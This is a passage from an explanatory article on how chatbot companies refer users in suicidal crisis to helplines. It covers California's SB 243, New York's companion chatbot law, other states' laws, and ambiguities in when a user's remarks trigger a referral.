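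Google's one-touch panel removes some of the practical obstacles, and the company has promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines worldwide increase their capacity. A company could test whether its referrals work by randomly varying how it offers them, then comparing how many users contact a helpline and, with their consent, how they feel a day later. Every group in such a trial should get some offer of help.

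### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and companies must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but the number of referrals doesn't measure whether they helped.

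New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services when they detect either. Both laws define the products they cover by their human-like or relationship-like qualities, so lawyers can argue about when a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion.

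Other states have followed quickly. By late October 2026, Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, had counted twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to give crisis referrals and tell users they are talking to an AI. Six states, including Illinois and Nevada, have laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. None of the laws in the survey was in force eighteen months earlier.

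The California and New York laws both depend on what a user "expresses", but neither specifies whether a metaphor, a joke or a story counts. Neither explicitly requires a chatbot to ask what an ambiguous remark means, or specifies how it should handle a farewell scene. A company could show a hotline to everyone who types the word "suicide" and plausibly claim to have met the referral duty, yet miss a user who asks for a goodbye story without using the word. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard may require more if a court decides that a company able to recognise such a hint should have acted on it.
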